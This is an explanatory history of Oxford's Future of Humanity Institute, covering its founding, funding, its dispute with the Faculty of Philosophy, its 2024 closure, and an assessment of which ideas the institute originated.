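# Accounts of the Future of Humanity Institute after its closure in 2024

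## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and who has written its history?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and what might cut them short. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Its researchers came from philosophy, mathematics, computer science and several other fields. They wrote about human extinction, the ethics of enhancing people with technology, artificial intelligence (AI), pandemics and the apparent absence of alien civilisations. The institute was based in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy ("the Faculty").

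Since the closure, former members, journalists, sympathisers and critics have published differing accounts of what FHI achieved and why it ended. Most of these writers worked there or relied on people who did. Because the Faculty has said almost nothing in public, much of the record gives only FHI's side of their quarrel, and it is hard to tell how much of it the Faculty would dispute.

### Four terms

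Bostrom started from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to radically extend human lifespans and abilities. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist community, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The second half of the definition includes disasters that people survive, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Bostrom was already publishing on the subject in 2002, three years before the institute was founded.

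Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The usual argument for it starts from the possibility that far more people will live in the future than are alive now. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a November 2024 article in the magazine Asterisk, the journalist Tom Ough traces the view to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit, the philosopher and economist John Broome, and Bostrom.

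Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, helped found the movement and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective. The movement began with poverty in the developing world and later focused increasingly on existential risk, which was FHI's subject. Donors close to the movement eventually paid for most of FHI's growth.

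### From three researchers to forty, and back

FHI began with a donation to Oxford in 2005 from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. He gave more than £70 million, then the largest donation in the university's history. The money set up what is now the Oxford Martin School, which funds research across the university's departments, and a small part of it went to Bostrom. Ough (2025), whose book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* has a chapter on FHI, establishes that Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher, and then made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI lore, Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner. Ough treats this story cautiously, since Bostrom says there was no single turning point and can no longer recall which dinner happened when, and Martin died in 2013.

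The grant was enough to support a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist and fellow Extropian, who arrived in January 2006 and stayed to the end. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the final report he released when FHI closed, Sandberg (2024) describes the first years as cramped. The institute's first big project was ENHANCE, a study of the ethics of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI's share concerned drugs and devices that might improve thinking. Around this work, the group developed three interests: technologies that might change the human condition, catastrophic risks, and methods for reasoning about such uncertain matters. Between November 2005 and July 2007 it produced 40 journal papers and 43 articles and book chapters, though Sandberg acknowledges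 that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the mission. In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited a book of that name.

By 2010 the enhancement work was winding down because, according to Sandberg, its likely effect on the coming years had begun to look minor compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it displaced the rest. FHI held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and shared an early manuscript with the participants. It hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012. The book came out in 2014 as *Superintelligence* and became a bestseller. The large grants for AI work arrived in 2015 and later, so FHI did not follow that funding into AI.

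FHI then grew quickly. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, the rules and institutions by which states and companies might manage AI, and the programme became FHI's largest team. FHI also formed a biosafety team. In 2018 it opened a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute, and a scholarship scheme for Oxford doctoral students. Sandberg puts the peak at around 40 staff in the years just before the pandemic, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. His report includes an October 2019 floor plan of Littlegate House, the office building in central Oxford where FHI was based, labelled as the point of maximal density.

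The decline started within about a year of that plan. FHI's hiring and fundraising were frozen in 2020, and the causes are still disputed. Sandberg writes that the Faculty imposed the freeze, while Ough writes that the university did, late in the year. Neither quotes the decision, so it is unclear from the public record which office made it or what reasons it gave. Ough adds that the freeze was occasionally eased through negotiation.

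In 2021 Dafoe's programme left the university and became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The same year FHI moved to Trajan House, on the edge of Oxford, which it shared with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar non-profits. By June 2022 its headcount was back to its 2017 level. The university suspended Bostrom for part of 2023 over an email on race and intelligence he wrote in 1996, then reinstated him in August. Late that year the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The researcher Lewis Hammond learned in March 2024 that FHI was closing when a university IT worker came to his desk to ask for the computer back.

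### Posts, contracts and money

An institute like FHI can raise its own money, but it needs its university to turn that money into jobs. The university had to approve each grant FHI was offered, and the money then had to reach a Faculty account before FHI could spend it. To hire someone, FHI needed Faculty administrators to process the appointment and, at least in the early years, had to satisfy a panel that included academics from outside the institute. Oxford's pay scale set the salary. The contract was temporary, and the Faculty decided whether to renew it. FHI's back office also depended on the Faculty. When Tanya Singh, who had held several senior operations posts, left in June 2022, the Faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

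A faculty that houses such an institute can therefore close it without formally abolishing it, by making no new appointments and waiting for the contracts to run out. Bostrom told Ough that he had expected the Faculty to "let us bleed out" in this way, and that the formal closure came as a relief.

The arrangement also explains an oddity in FHI's finances. Most of the figures below come from Sandberg, who gives them in several currencies.

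| Source | Years | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3m | Starting and running FHI |
| Martin School, Future of Technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2m, plus £225,000 from a private donor | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance models |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 | Donations |
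| Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit | 2015 | $1.8m | AI safety research |
| European Research Council | 2015 | €2m | A project on uncertainty and precaution |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6m | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3m | Largely unrestricted |

Other records mostly agree with Sandberg's account. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a volunteer chronology, puts the 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) at $1,995,425, which fits Sandberg's figure in pounds. It also records that $1.5 million of the Future of Life Institute's money went to Bostrom for a research centre on AI strategy. FHI's own announcement of that award credited Elon Musk with the funding, and newspapers recalled the connection in 2024. There is an apparent conflict over when the Oxford Martin School's funding ended. According to the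 School's web page *The Future of Humanity Institute*, direct funding ended in 2012, whereas Sandberg reports School money arriving until 2014. The word "direct" probably explains the difference, since the later money came through a separate programme that Bostrom also ran.

Sandberg divides FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The amounts he reports match that split roughly, and only without the two awards of 2015, which he may have left out because FHI spent most of that money later. He also gives no figure for the European Union's payments under ENHANCE. The percentages therefore understate how much the institute relied on project grants in those years.

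Such grants influenced what FHI worked on. Amlin's money paid for a scoring system for systemic risk in insurance, which Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit. He also quotes a complaint from the discussion site LessWrong that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant research because it lacked unrestricted funds.

Open Philanthropy changed that. Its 2018 grant alone was about three times everything that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given before 2016, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the Faculty's history. Sandberg describes the money as unrestricted, and researchers could now set up their own subgroups with wide freedom over what they studied. But Sandberg says a large part of the grant was still unspent when FHI closed, because the Faculty had little capacity to process appointments and then froze them. The freeze affected him,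 and the Faculty has published no figures of its own. If he is right, hiring, and no longer money, limited FHI's size after 2018.

### Who has told the story

The earliest account is the four-paragraph statement that replaced FHI's website on the day of the closure. Ough reports that Ord posted it after staff gathered in an Oxford pub. In it, FHI wrote of "increasing administrative headwinds" within the Faculty, gave the dates of the freeze and the contract decision, and listed the fields it claimed to have helped start.

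Sandberg's report appeared at the same time. He calls it an oral history and warns that "it will not be unbiased, nor complete". The university's research repository received the file on 12 April, four days before the closure. Its entry lists the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) as publisher and the Philosophy Faculty as the author's department. The statement's first two sentences also open the first chapter of the report, after its preamble, and the sentence on the freeze is identical in both, so where the two documents agree, they amount to a single insider account. Sandberg also wrote a more personal blog post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), for reflections that had not fitted into the report.

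On 17 April, Pablo (2024) posted a link to the report, with its abstract and an excerpt, on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Former staff and readers then debated the closure there. The most important contribution for this history came from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been FHI's administrator before he became the founding executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. He argued that FHI had caused some of its own trouble. His first-hand knowledge of the administration came from the institute's earlier years, so he is a better witness to its relations with Oxford then than to the freeze.

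Sympathisers also wrote about FHI. Fin Moorhouse, a former research scholar who had worked alongside Ord, published a farewell that listed the ideas FHI had coined. The post *Express interest in an “FHI of the West”* proposed a successor under Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong. Its author had known of the freeze for "a year or two" through private conversations. This is hearsay, but it shows that people around FHI were discussing the freeze well before the statement made it public.

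The press reports of April and May 2024 add less independent evidence than one might expect from their number. To explain the closure, 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quoted the website statement, and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* relied on Sandberg's report. The Guardian instead ran a headline about an "Elon Musk-backed philosopher" and retold effective altruism's scandals.

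Oxford said in a three-sentence statement that it regularly reviews how best to organise its research, that it had decided after such a review to close FHI, and that it recognised the institute's "important contribution" to the field. It gave no reason for the closure. When Ough later sent a detailed list of questions, the university replied with the same text.

Ough's article is the first long account by someone who had not worked at FHI. He interviewed Bostrom, Sandberg, Singh, Hammond and other former staff, some of them anonymously, and read the 2021 resignation letter in which Owen Cotton-Barratt, the head of the Research Scholars Programme, criticised Bostrom's management. The chapter in Ough's 2025 book retells the article at greater length and with more dissenting views. It adds Carla Cremer, a former research scholar who thinks a good part of FHI's research was of low quality, and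 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. It also corrects some dates, such as that of Bostrom's argument that people may be living in a computer simulation, which the article dates to 2001 and the book to 2003, the year he published it.

Ough is an outsider who first visited FHI as a young newspaper reporter in 2015, and he writes of its people with evident affection. Bostrom hosts the chapter on his own website with Ough's permission, and FHI's surviving site links to both the chapter and the article. This suggests that FHI's side found the overall picture acceptable, but it needn't count against either piece, since both contain plenty that is unflattering to Bostrom.

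Timelines Wiki is useful for grants and hires up to about 2019, but much less useful after that. It dates Sandberg's report and his blog post to January 2024, although the blog post describes the closure in April. The mistake may come from the repository entry, which gives a nominal publication date of 1 January. Timelines Wiki also lists an expansion of FHI's Research Scholars Programme in September 2022, which is hard to reconcile with a freeze that had stopped the intake of new scholars and with Cotton-Barratt's departure a year earlier.

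No named member of the Faculty's leadership comments in any of these accounts. Several former staff told Ough that relations worsened after Chris Timpson became chair of the Faculty in 2018, and Timpson declined to comment. The closest source to the Faculty in Ough's book is an anonymous academic "with links" to it, who thought paperwork had killed FHI.

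## What does the institute's own final report say and leave out?

Sandberg's report is the fullest account of FHI by an insider, and later writers have drawn on it repeatedly. It is mainly about research. Of its 92 pages, 33 cover the topics FHI worked on, and another 25 contain photographs. The institute's history takes up twelve pages, and only the last two cover 2020 onwards. About half of that is about work done during the pandemic, so FHI's quarrel with the Faculty gets about one page, though Sandberg also mentions it in passing elsewhere.

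Sandberg calls the report an oral history, though it fits that label only loosely. Oral historians usually record several witnesses by name and preserve their disagreements. Sandberg took input from colleagues without saying who they were or what each contributed. On how FHI worked, he quotes at length only Bostrom, one unnamed member and, in a footnote, the LessWrong comment. He writes mostly as "we", so it is often unclear whether a judgement is his own or the group's.

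Sandberg's entry in Oxford's research repository adds that the document is a research summary, which is more accurate. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* lists it as technical report 2024-1, the first in that series since 2022. *The Misfit Prodigy*, the chapter on the institute in Ough's book (2025), calls it the institute's official retrospective, but Sandberg claims only to give his own perspective.

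Sandberg's 147 footnotes mostly cite publications and archived web pages, so readers can easily check what FHI published and when. None cites a letter, minutes or an email about the freeze or the contracts, so the report's account of those matters rests on Sandberg's testimony.

### The greenhouse

Sandberg begins with his surprise that FHI ever existed. Academic funders prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home department, and in 2005 FHI had none of these. Martin's money allowed Bostrom to hire people and shield them from the usual demands of academic life. Even the EU's grant for work on human enhancement gave them some of this freedom. The researchers produced the papers they had promised and used the project's protection to pursue the questions that really interested them.

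Sandberg compares FHI's work to raising seedlings in a greenhouse. Its researchers looked for important questions that others had overlooked and showed that progress was possible. They then drew in other people, suggested research directions, and let each topic go once it could continue elsewhere. The insurance work, for example, passed to a collaboration with Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's research on automation began in the future technology programme that Bostrom ran and continued in a separate Oxford Martin programme on employment. It produced the much-cited estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk.

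GovAI fits this pattern less well. Sandberg counts it among FHI's successes, but he also writes that it left the university to escape bureaucratic restrictions. By his account, then, FHI's largest team left at least partly because the institute had become a bad place to work. He is also inconsistent about whose restrictions these were. In the history chapter he blames the Faculty's administration, and in the research chapter he blames university bureaucracy in general. Both may have played a part, but the difference matters because the report otherwise blames the Faculty.

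### What FHI said it was for

An appendix to the report tracks FHI's stated mission through archived copies of its website.

| Year | Stated purpose, shortened |
|---|---|
| 2005 | To become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects" and study how technology may change human beings |
| 2007 | To pursue big-picture questions and work out how to understand, evaluate and respond to radical change |
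| 2008 | To bring "excellent scholarship" to big-picture questions |
| 2010 | To bring "careful thinking" to big-picture questions about humanity and its prospects |
| 2011 | To clarify the choices that will shape the long-term future, as "the leading research centre" on such questions |
| 2016 | To shed light on crucial considerations for humanity's future and work where FHI could do the most good |
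| 2017 | To explore what people can do now to ensure a long and flourishing future |
| 2020 | Much the same aim, now as a "unique world-leading research center" |

(A crucial consideration, in Bostrom's sense, is one that would radically change which actions look best.)

Sandberg pokes fun at some of these, calling the 2008 version bland and the 2011 version boastful, but he concludes that the goals stayed fairly clear throughout. This seems right about the subject matter, since nearly every version refers to big-picture questions or the long-term future. But the aim shifted from understanding and evaluating humanity's prospects in 2005 to improving them by 2017. Staff had made this change among themselves by 2011, when they described FHI at a strategy meeting as primarily about improving the future of humanity. Three years later they noted that perhaps they should add "understanding".

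The 2016 website also set out three conditions for taking up a question. It had to be critically important and unduly neglected, and FHI had to have some idea of how to make progress on it. Effective altruists choose causes by almost the same tests, which they call importance, neglectedness and tractability. The movement probably influenced FHI's conditions, since Sandberg writes elsewhere in the report that it influenced how FHI picked its topics.

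None of the mission statements Sandberg quotes mentions AI or existential risk, the subjects for which FHI became best known, so they are a better guide to how FHI wished to present itself than to what its researchers did. The 2020 version was the last, because FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022. Sandberg doesn't explain how that happened.

### "The Oxford"

In the final pages of the history chapter, Sandberg writes that FHI's last years suffered from "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He thinks the institute's quick, flexible way of working was poorly suited to the rigid rules and slow decisions around it.

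As evidence, he cites a joke by one of FHI's administrators, who invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it had taken to get one small grant paid into FHI's account within the Faculty. The funder and the university had already approved the grant, so the emails concerned only the last step of making the money available to spend. At five minutes per email, they would have taken almost 26 hours, or more than three working days.

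The earlier approvals matter because they show that the delay was in the Faculty and not in the university's central offices. Beyond that, it is hard to know how much to conclude from the example. Sandberg doesn't give the size or date of the grant, or say how long the exchange lasted. The number of emails also can't show whether the Faculty's administrators asked pointless questions or FHI sent them incomplete answers. The case was presumably extreme, since a joke unit was named after it. Ough repeats the figure but takes it from Sandberg, who is still the only published source for it.

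Other complaints are scattered through the report. Under the heading "What we did well", Sandberg writes that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and that it could not hire anyone without a conventional academic background. He thinks this hurt minority candidates and in some instances practically blocked FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. He describes no individual case. According to a photo caption, regulations kept FHI's members out of its nap room.

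The report also includes a more favourable view of Oxford, in a poem that Bostrom wrote in 2018, two years before the freeze. He likened the university to a creaky wheel that needs a thousand years to turn, but he thought its inefficiency left hiding places where something as odd as FHI could grow. Sandberg reprints the poem without remarking that Bostrom credits the same slow institution with sheltering FHI.

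### Three admissions

About forty pages after the complaint of suffocation, Sandberg turns to FHI's own mistakes, in three paragraphs headed "Where we failed".

He first admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics and socialising to form a stable relationship with the Faculty. He argues that an organisation inside a larger one has to look after that relationship, and that both sides have to see that their interests coincide. An FHI veteran told Ough that in 2019 staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many suggested some form of administrative trouble, and the specific suggestions included a hiring freeze. If the veteran remembers this correctly, people at FHI had thought of the risk of a freeze a year before it happened, though they may not have been able to prevent it.

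Sandberg also admits that FHI several times made serious missteps in its dealings with other parts of the university because it misjudged how people would take a message. He recommends finding friendly local people who can translate between the two cultures. Somewhat awkwardly, the history chapter ends with a long quotation from Bostrom that contrasts the calibre of FHI's administrators with that of "typical university administrators", a comparison that faculty staff who read the report would probably not have taken well.

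Finally, he thinks FHI kept its informal structure for too long. A small group can manage with little organisation, but a larger one needs more, and it is hard to add it without paralysing the institute or leaving too much with too few people. He writes, "In my opinion we somewhat failed", in one of the few places where he separates his own view from the group's.

These are real concessions, and the first bears directly on why FHI ended, but they are much vaguer than the complaints. Sandberg gives a number for the emails and dates for the freeze and the contract decision, but he doesn't describe any specific misstep in communication or say when one happened. He also doesn't connect the admissions to the freeze. Someone who read only the history chapter would conclude that the Faculty's bureaucracy brought FHI down. "Where we failed" gives reason to suspect that FHI contributed, but not enough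 detail to tell how much.

Two of the admissions also resemble criticisms in Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter. According to Ough, Cotton-Barratt wrote that Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Sandberg also mentions a lack of delegation and neglect of the university, but he attributes these failures to "we", meaning the whole group, rather than to Bostrom. It isn't known whether Sandberg had the letter in mind.

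The Future of Humanity Institute made no such admission in its website statement. The statement's paragraph on the closure describes only the Faculty's actions. Both the statement and Sandberg's report say that the institute "was closed down", without identifying who made the final decision.

The report is harsher about the Faculty than the statement is, and more honest about FHI. Brevity may explain some of the difference, since a four-paragraph notice has little room for self-criticism. But the report was already in the repository when the statement went up, so anyone drafting a summary could have drawn on its admissions. The statement also had room for a closing paragraph on FHI's influence, which includes a dig at the "margins of a single philosophy department".

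### The missing events

Sandberg leaves out four episodes from FHI's last three years:

- Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter of August 2021
- the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been planning to give large sums to longtermist causes
- Bostrom's 1996 email, which he published with an apology in January 2023
- his suspension and the university's investigation, which ended that August

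A search of the full text confirms that all four are missing. The report does not contain the names FTX or Bankman-Fried, or the words "apology", "suspension" or "resignation". It uses "email" only in other contexts, such as the joke about the 308 emails, and "investigation" only to mean research.

All of these events fall between the start of the freeze in 2020 and the contract decision of late 2023. Sandberg attributes GovAI's departure in 2021 to bureaucracy and the loss of lead researchers to the freeze. His account may therefore overstate how much the Faculty's restrictions explain. Cotton-Barratt left during the freeze, which may well have contributed to his decision, but his letter was about Bostrom's management. The report also mentions a panel on transhumanism in February 2023 and includes a photograph from that April. Both dates fall between Bostrom's apology and the end of the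 investigation, but nothing in the report suggests that the director was in trouble. Sandberg mentions fairness to minorities only in a complaint about Oxford's hiring rules.

At least some of these omissions may have an innocent explanation, since a technical report that summarises research would not normally cover a disciplinary case or a donor's fraud. But Sandberg evidently didn't exclude things merely because they had little to do with research. He tells of an early logo that a professor compared to the sign on a men's toilet, and he includes a picture of the large rubber duck that staff moved around the office.

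The report's date explains less. The investigation had been over for about eight months when the repository received the file, and Sandberg knew about the email because he had posted Bostrom's apology to Twitter. The timing may still have mattered, because Sandberg's repository entry lists him under the Philosophy Faculty, and if he was still its employee, he had good reason to be careful about a personnel case.

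Confidentiality is a better reason for leaving out the investigation and Cotton-Barratt's letter. Universities usually treat investigations of their staff as private. Cotton-Barratt had addressed his letter to Bostrom and shared it with staff and some allies of the institute, and Ough read it only because Cotton-Barratt agreed to show it to him. But confidentiality is not a reason to leave out the email, which Bostrom had published, or FTX, which newspapers all over the world had covered.

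Sandberg may also have thought that the email was irrelevant to the closure. Bostrom told Ough that when he asked the university, it said the email had played no part. If Sandberg accepted this answer, he could in good faith have left the email out of his explanation of why FHI closed. The email would still belong in a history of the final years, since for part of 2023 the university barred FHI's director from contacting his colleagues or doing any of the institute's work.

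The omissions may be self-protective, since they suit FHI, and Bostrom in particular. With these events left out, the Faculty appears to be the main cause of FHI's decline, and the institute's own failings look collective and fairly mild. Bostrom had a new book out, which Sandberg mentions, and other staff presumably needed new posts, so they all had reputations to protect.

But Sandberg also left out things that would have helped FHI's case. The university told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist. Sandberg could hardly have mentioned this without mentioning the accusation, but two other stories didn't raise that problem. Ough reports that FHI's Jan Kulveit had to give up expanding a COVID-19 forecasting project because it was too hard to get the university to accept the money. FHI staff also told Ough they suspected that the Faculty had sabotaged a plan to move the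 institute to the physics faculty. Someone who simply wanted to defend FHI would probably have used at least the story about Kulveit's project.

A reluctance to blame individuals would explain more of the pattern. Sandberg praises many people by name, but he names nobody in the Faculty as responsible for the freeze and nobody at FHI as responsible for its mistakes. The email, the suspension and the resignation letter all concern Bostrom's conduct or his management, so the same reluctance would also have kept them out of the report. This is kind in a farewell to the institute, but in effect it protects Bostrom, its director, more than anyone else.

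The omission of FTX is harder to explain in this way, because Sandberg could have mentioned its collapse without blaming anyone at FHI. His report has a section on what effective altruism and the institute gave each other. That section doesn't mention Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's best-known donor, who had turned out to be a fraud more than a year before Sandberg finished the report.

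## How much of the claimed intellectual achievement was the institute's own?

Sandberg says little about FHI's last years, but he readily credits it with new ideas. Near the end of his survey of the research, he lists twelve concepts that he describes as "originally invented at FHI" and now almost commonplace in discussions of humanity's future. They include existential risk and information hazards, and he adds "numerous concepts in technical AI safety".

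The day after the closure, Moorhouse posted a comment on the EA Forum listing fourteen insights for which he thought FHI could claim "significant credit". Readers gave it more votes than any other comment in the thread. Only four of his entries match Sandberg's by name: existential risk, crucial considerations, information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. Moorhouse also lists arguments for taking AI risk seriously, a test for bias in ethics, and an attempt to explain why nobody has found aliens. He adds that FHI incubated research on AI governance, engineered pandemics and digital minds, meaning software that might deserve moral consideration.

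If both men are right, one small institute supplied much of the vocabulary people now use to discuss humanity's survival and started several fields of research. On its surviving website, the Future of Humanity Institute claims only that it was "involved in the germination" of ideas such as existential risk and longtermism.

### What the dates show

Most of the dates below come from Sandberg's own footnotes and the list of publications on FHI's website.

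| Idea | Meaning | First published | Author | Did FHI exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory engineering | Using known physics to work out what future machines could do | By 1992 | Eric Drexler | No |
| Great Filter | Some step between lifeless matter and a spacefaring civilisation must be very unlikely, since the sky looks empty | 1998 | Robin Hanson | No |
| Existential risk | A risk of extinction or of permanently losing humanity's potential | 2002 | Bostrom | No |
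| Differential technological development | Speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones | 2002 | Bostrom | No |
| Astronomical waste | The value lost while the resources of space go unused | 2003 | Bostrom | No |
| Reversal test | If people oppose increasing a trait, ask whether they would favour reducing it; if not, they may just prefer the status quo | 2006 | Bostrom and Ord | Yes |
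| Anthropic shadow | Nobody can observe a past disaster that would have prevented observers, so history may understate some risks | 2010 | Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom | Yes |
| Information hazard | True information that can do harm | 2011 | Bostrom | Yes |
| Unilateralist's curse | When any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, harmful acts become too likely | 2012 as a technical report, 2016 as a paper | Armstrong; then Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg | Yes |
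| Moral trade | A deal between people with different moral views that both think improves the world | 2015 | Ord | Yes |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | Some level of technology may wreck civilisation by default unless the world coordinates | 2019 | Bostrom | Yes |

At least four of Sandberg's twelve concepts were therefore not invented at FHI. One of his own footnotes says that Bostrom introduced differential technological development in 2002, and the website marks the papers of 2002 and 2003 as "pre-FHI". He is inconsistent about exploratory engineering. He first introduces Drexler as a pioneer of the method who joined FHI in 2011, but about twenty pages later writes that Drexler pioneered it at FHI. Drexler had already set it out in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

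Whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain's functional structure into software, is a doubtful fifth case because FHI didn't invent the concept. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had already described moving a mind into a computer. FHI made a substantial contribution with a workshop in 2007 and a roadmap in 2008 that set out the technical advances emulation would need.

The Great Filter is on neither list. Sandberg discusses it elsewhere as the argument of an "FHI associate", a label that covers people who worked mainly at other institutions. Hanson, who made the argument, was an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. Counting associates' work as FHI's own makes the list of achievements much longer.

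Moorhouse's claims hold up better, partly because they are more careful. He concedes that the phrase "existential risk" already existed, but credits Bostrom with giving it a principled meaning. He traces four other terms to FHI publications: existential hope (the chance that the future goes much better than expected), vulnerable world, unilateralist's curse and information hazard. The publication dates support him on all four. But the first three entries on his list (existential risk, the case for worrying about AI and the importance of the long-term future) have the longest history before FHI and are probably the most influential.

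Bostrom published his paper on existential risk in 2002, before he founded FHI to pursue his ideas. The systematic work came later, with the 2008 book on global catastrophes, Bostrom's 2013 article on existential risk as a global priority, and a 2015 report in which Cotton-Barratt and Ord tied the concept to the expected value of the future. It would be fair to say that the concept was developed at FHI, but saying it was invented there credits the institute with work Bostrom had done without it.

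The work that Bostrom didn't write is a better test of what the institute added. Five of Moorhouse's fourteen entries rest on publications without Bostrom as an author. One is a 2019 paper by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and the Oxford biologist Michael Bonsall on the risk of extinction from natural causes. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if nature often wiped out species like ours. If the annual risk were 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting this long. At 1 in 14,000, the chance would be below one in a million. An obvious objection is that survivors will always find that they have survived, whatever the risk was. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall could draw on years of FHI work on this kind of bias to address it. Sandberg concludes that most existential risk today comes from human activity.

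Another of the five is *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. The paradox is that the galaxy has so many stars that intelligent life should be common, yet nobody has seen any sign of it. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying best guesses for several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins. The paper includes a toy example with nine such factors, each guessed at 0.1. With 100 billion stars, this predicts 100 civilisations in the galaxy, so an empty galaxy looks almost impossible. If each factor is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average prediction is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 21%, because a few low values can bring the product close to zero. Seeing no sign of other civilisations is then much less surprising. The argument was original, and it came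 from people whom FHI had brought together.

The remaining entries are moral trade, existential hope and Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler criticised the assumption, common in AI safety research, that advanced AI would be a single agent with its own goals, and argued that a collection of specialised services could do much of the same work with less risk. His report is evidence that FHI allowed disagreement, although Sandberg wrote after the closure that the institute's shared picture of the future may have needed "more constant challenge".

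Sandberg also makes a caveat that should be more prominent. At the start of the research chapter, 33 pages before the chapter on concepts, he writes that FHI was often not the only early actor and that many of its associates "contributed the lion's share of field building". He credits FHI with formalising AI safety discussions that were already going on. For example, Bostrom's 2012 paper on the motives of advanced AI argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that systems with very different goals would still tend to seek resources and protect themselves. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had published much of the second argument in 2008. Bostrom stated both claims precisely and gave them names that are still used.

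### The unilateralist's curse

This idea did start at FHI. Suppose several people could each publish a dangerous piece of information. All of them mean well, and publishing would in fact do more harm than good, but each has some probability *p* of wrongly concluding the opposite. A given person holds back with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* people judge independently, all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one publishes is:

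1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each person has a 10% chance of mistakenly publishing, the chance that at least one of them does is 41% in a group of five and 65% in a group of ten. The group does worse because whoever is most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone, even though each person is as careful as before.

In their 2016 paper, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They can pool their evidence before anyone acts, or defer to a group decision. If they can't talk, each can treat being the one who wants to act as a sign of having overestimated the benefits. In the simple model, where each person errs 10% of the time, a majority of five people would make the same mistake less than 1% of the time. Without any coordination, ten people would each have to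 cut their error rate to about 1% to bring the group's risk back down to 10%. Sandberg would rather have institutions that coordinate such decisions than rely on individuals to conform.

The formula exaggerates the danger when people share the same evidence, because they then tend to make the same mistakes. Conformity would also stop someone who is right when everyone else is wrong.

The Future of Humanity Institute lists a 2012 technical report by Armstrong with "unilateralist's curse" in its title, so the name was in use there four years before the main paper appeared. Economists had long known of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has probably overestimated what the item is worth. FHI's contribution was to see that the same thing can happen to altruists, and to work out what they should do about it. It shares a little of this credit with the Uehiro Centre for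 Practical Ethics, its neighbour in Littlegate House, where Douglas worked.

### Asking experts when AI will arrive

Sandberg writes that FHI pioneered systematic surveys of experts about the future of AI. FHI improved this method more than it invented it. The British AI researcher Donald Michie had published a poll of computer scientists in 1973, and Seth Baum and two colleagues questioned people at an AI conference in 2009.

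For FHI's first survey, Sandberg and Bostrom polled participants at the institute's January 2011 conference and received only 35 replies. The median respondent gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050. Attendees were hardly representative of the field, since most presumably came because they took the prospect seriously.

Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed a wider group in a study published in 2016. They wrote to 549 people, drawn from two specialist conferences, a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by some point between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents put the probability that it would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity at about one in three. But two of the four groups had again come from conferences likely to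 attract believers.

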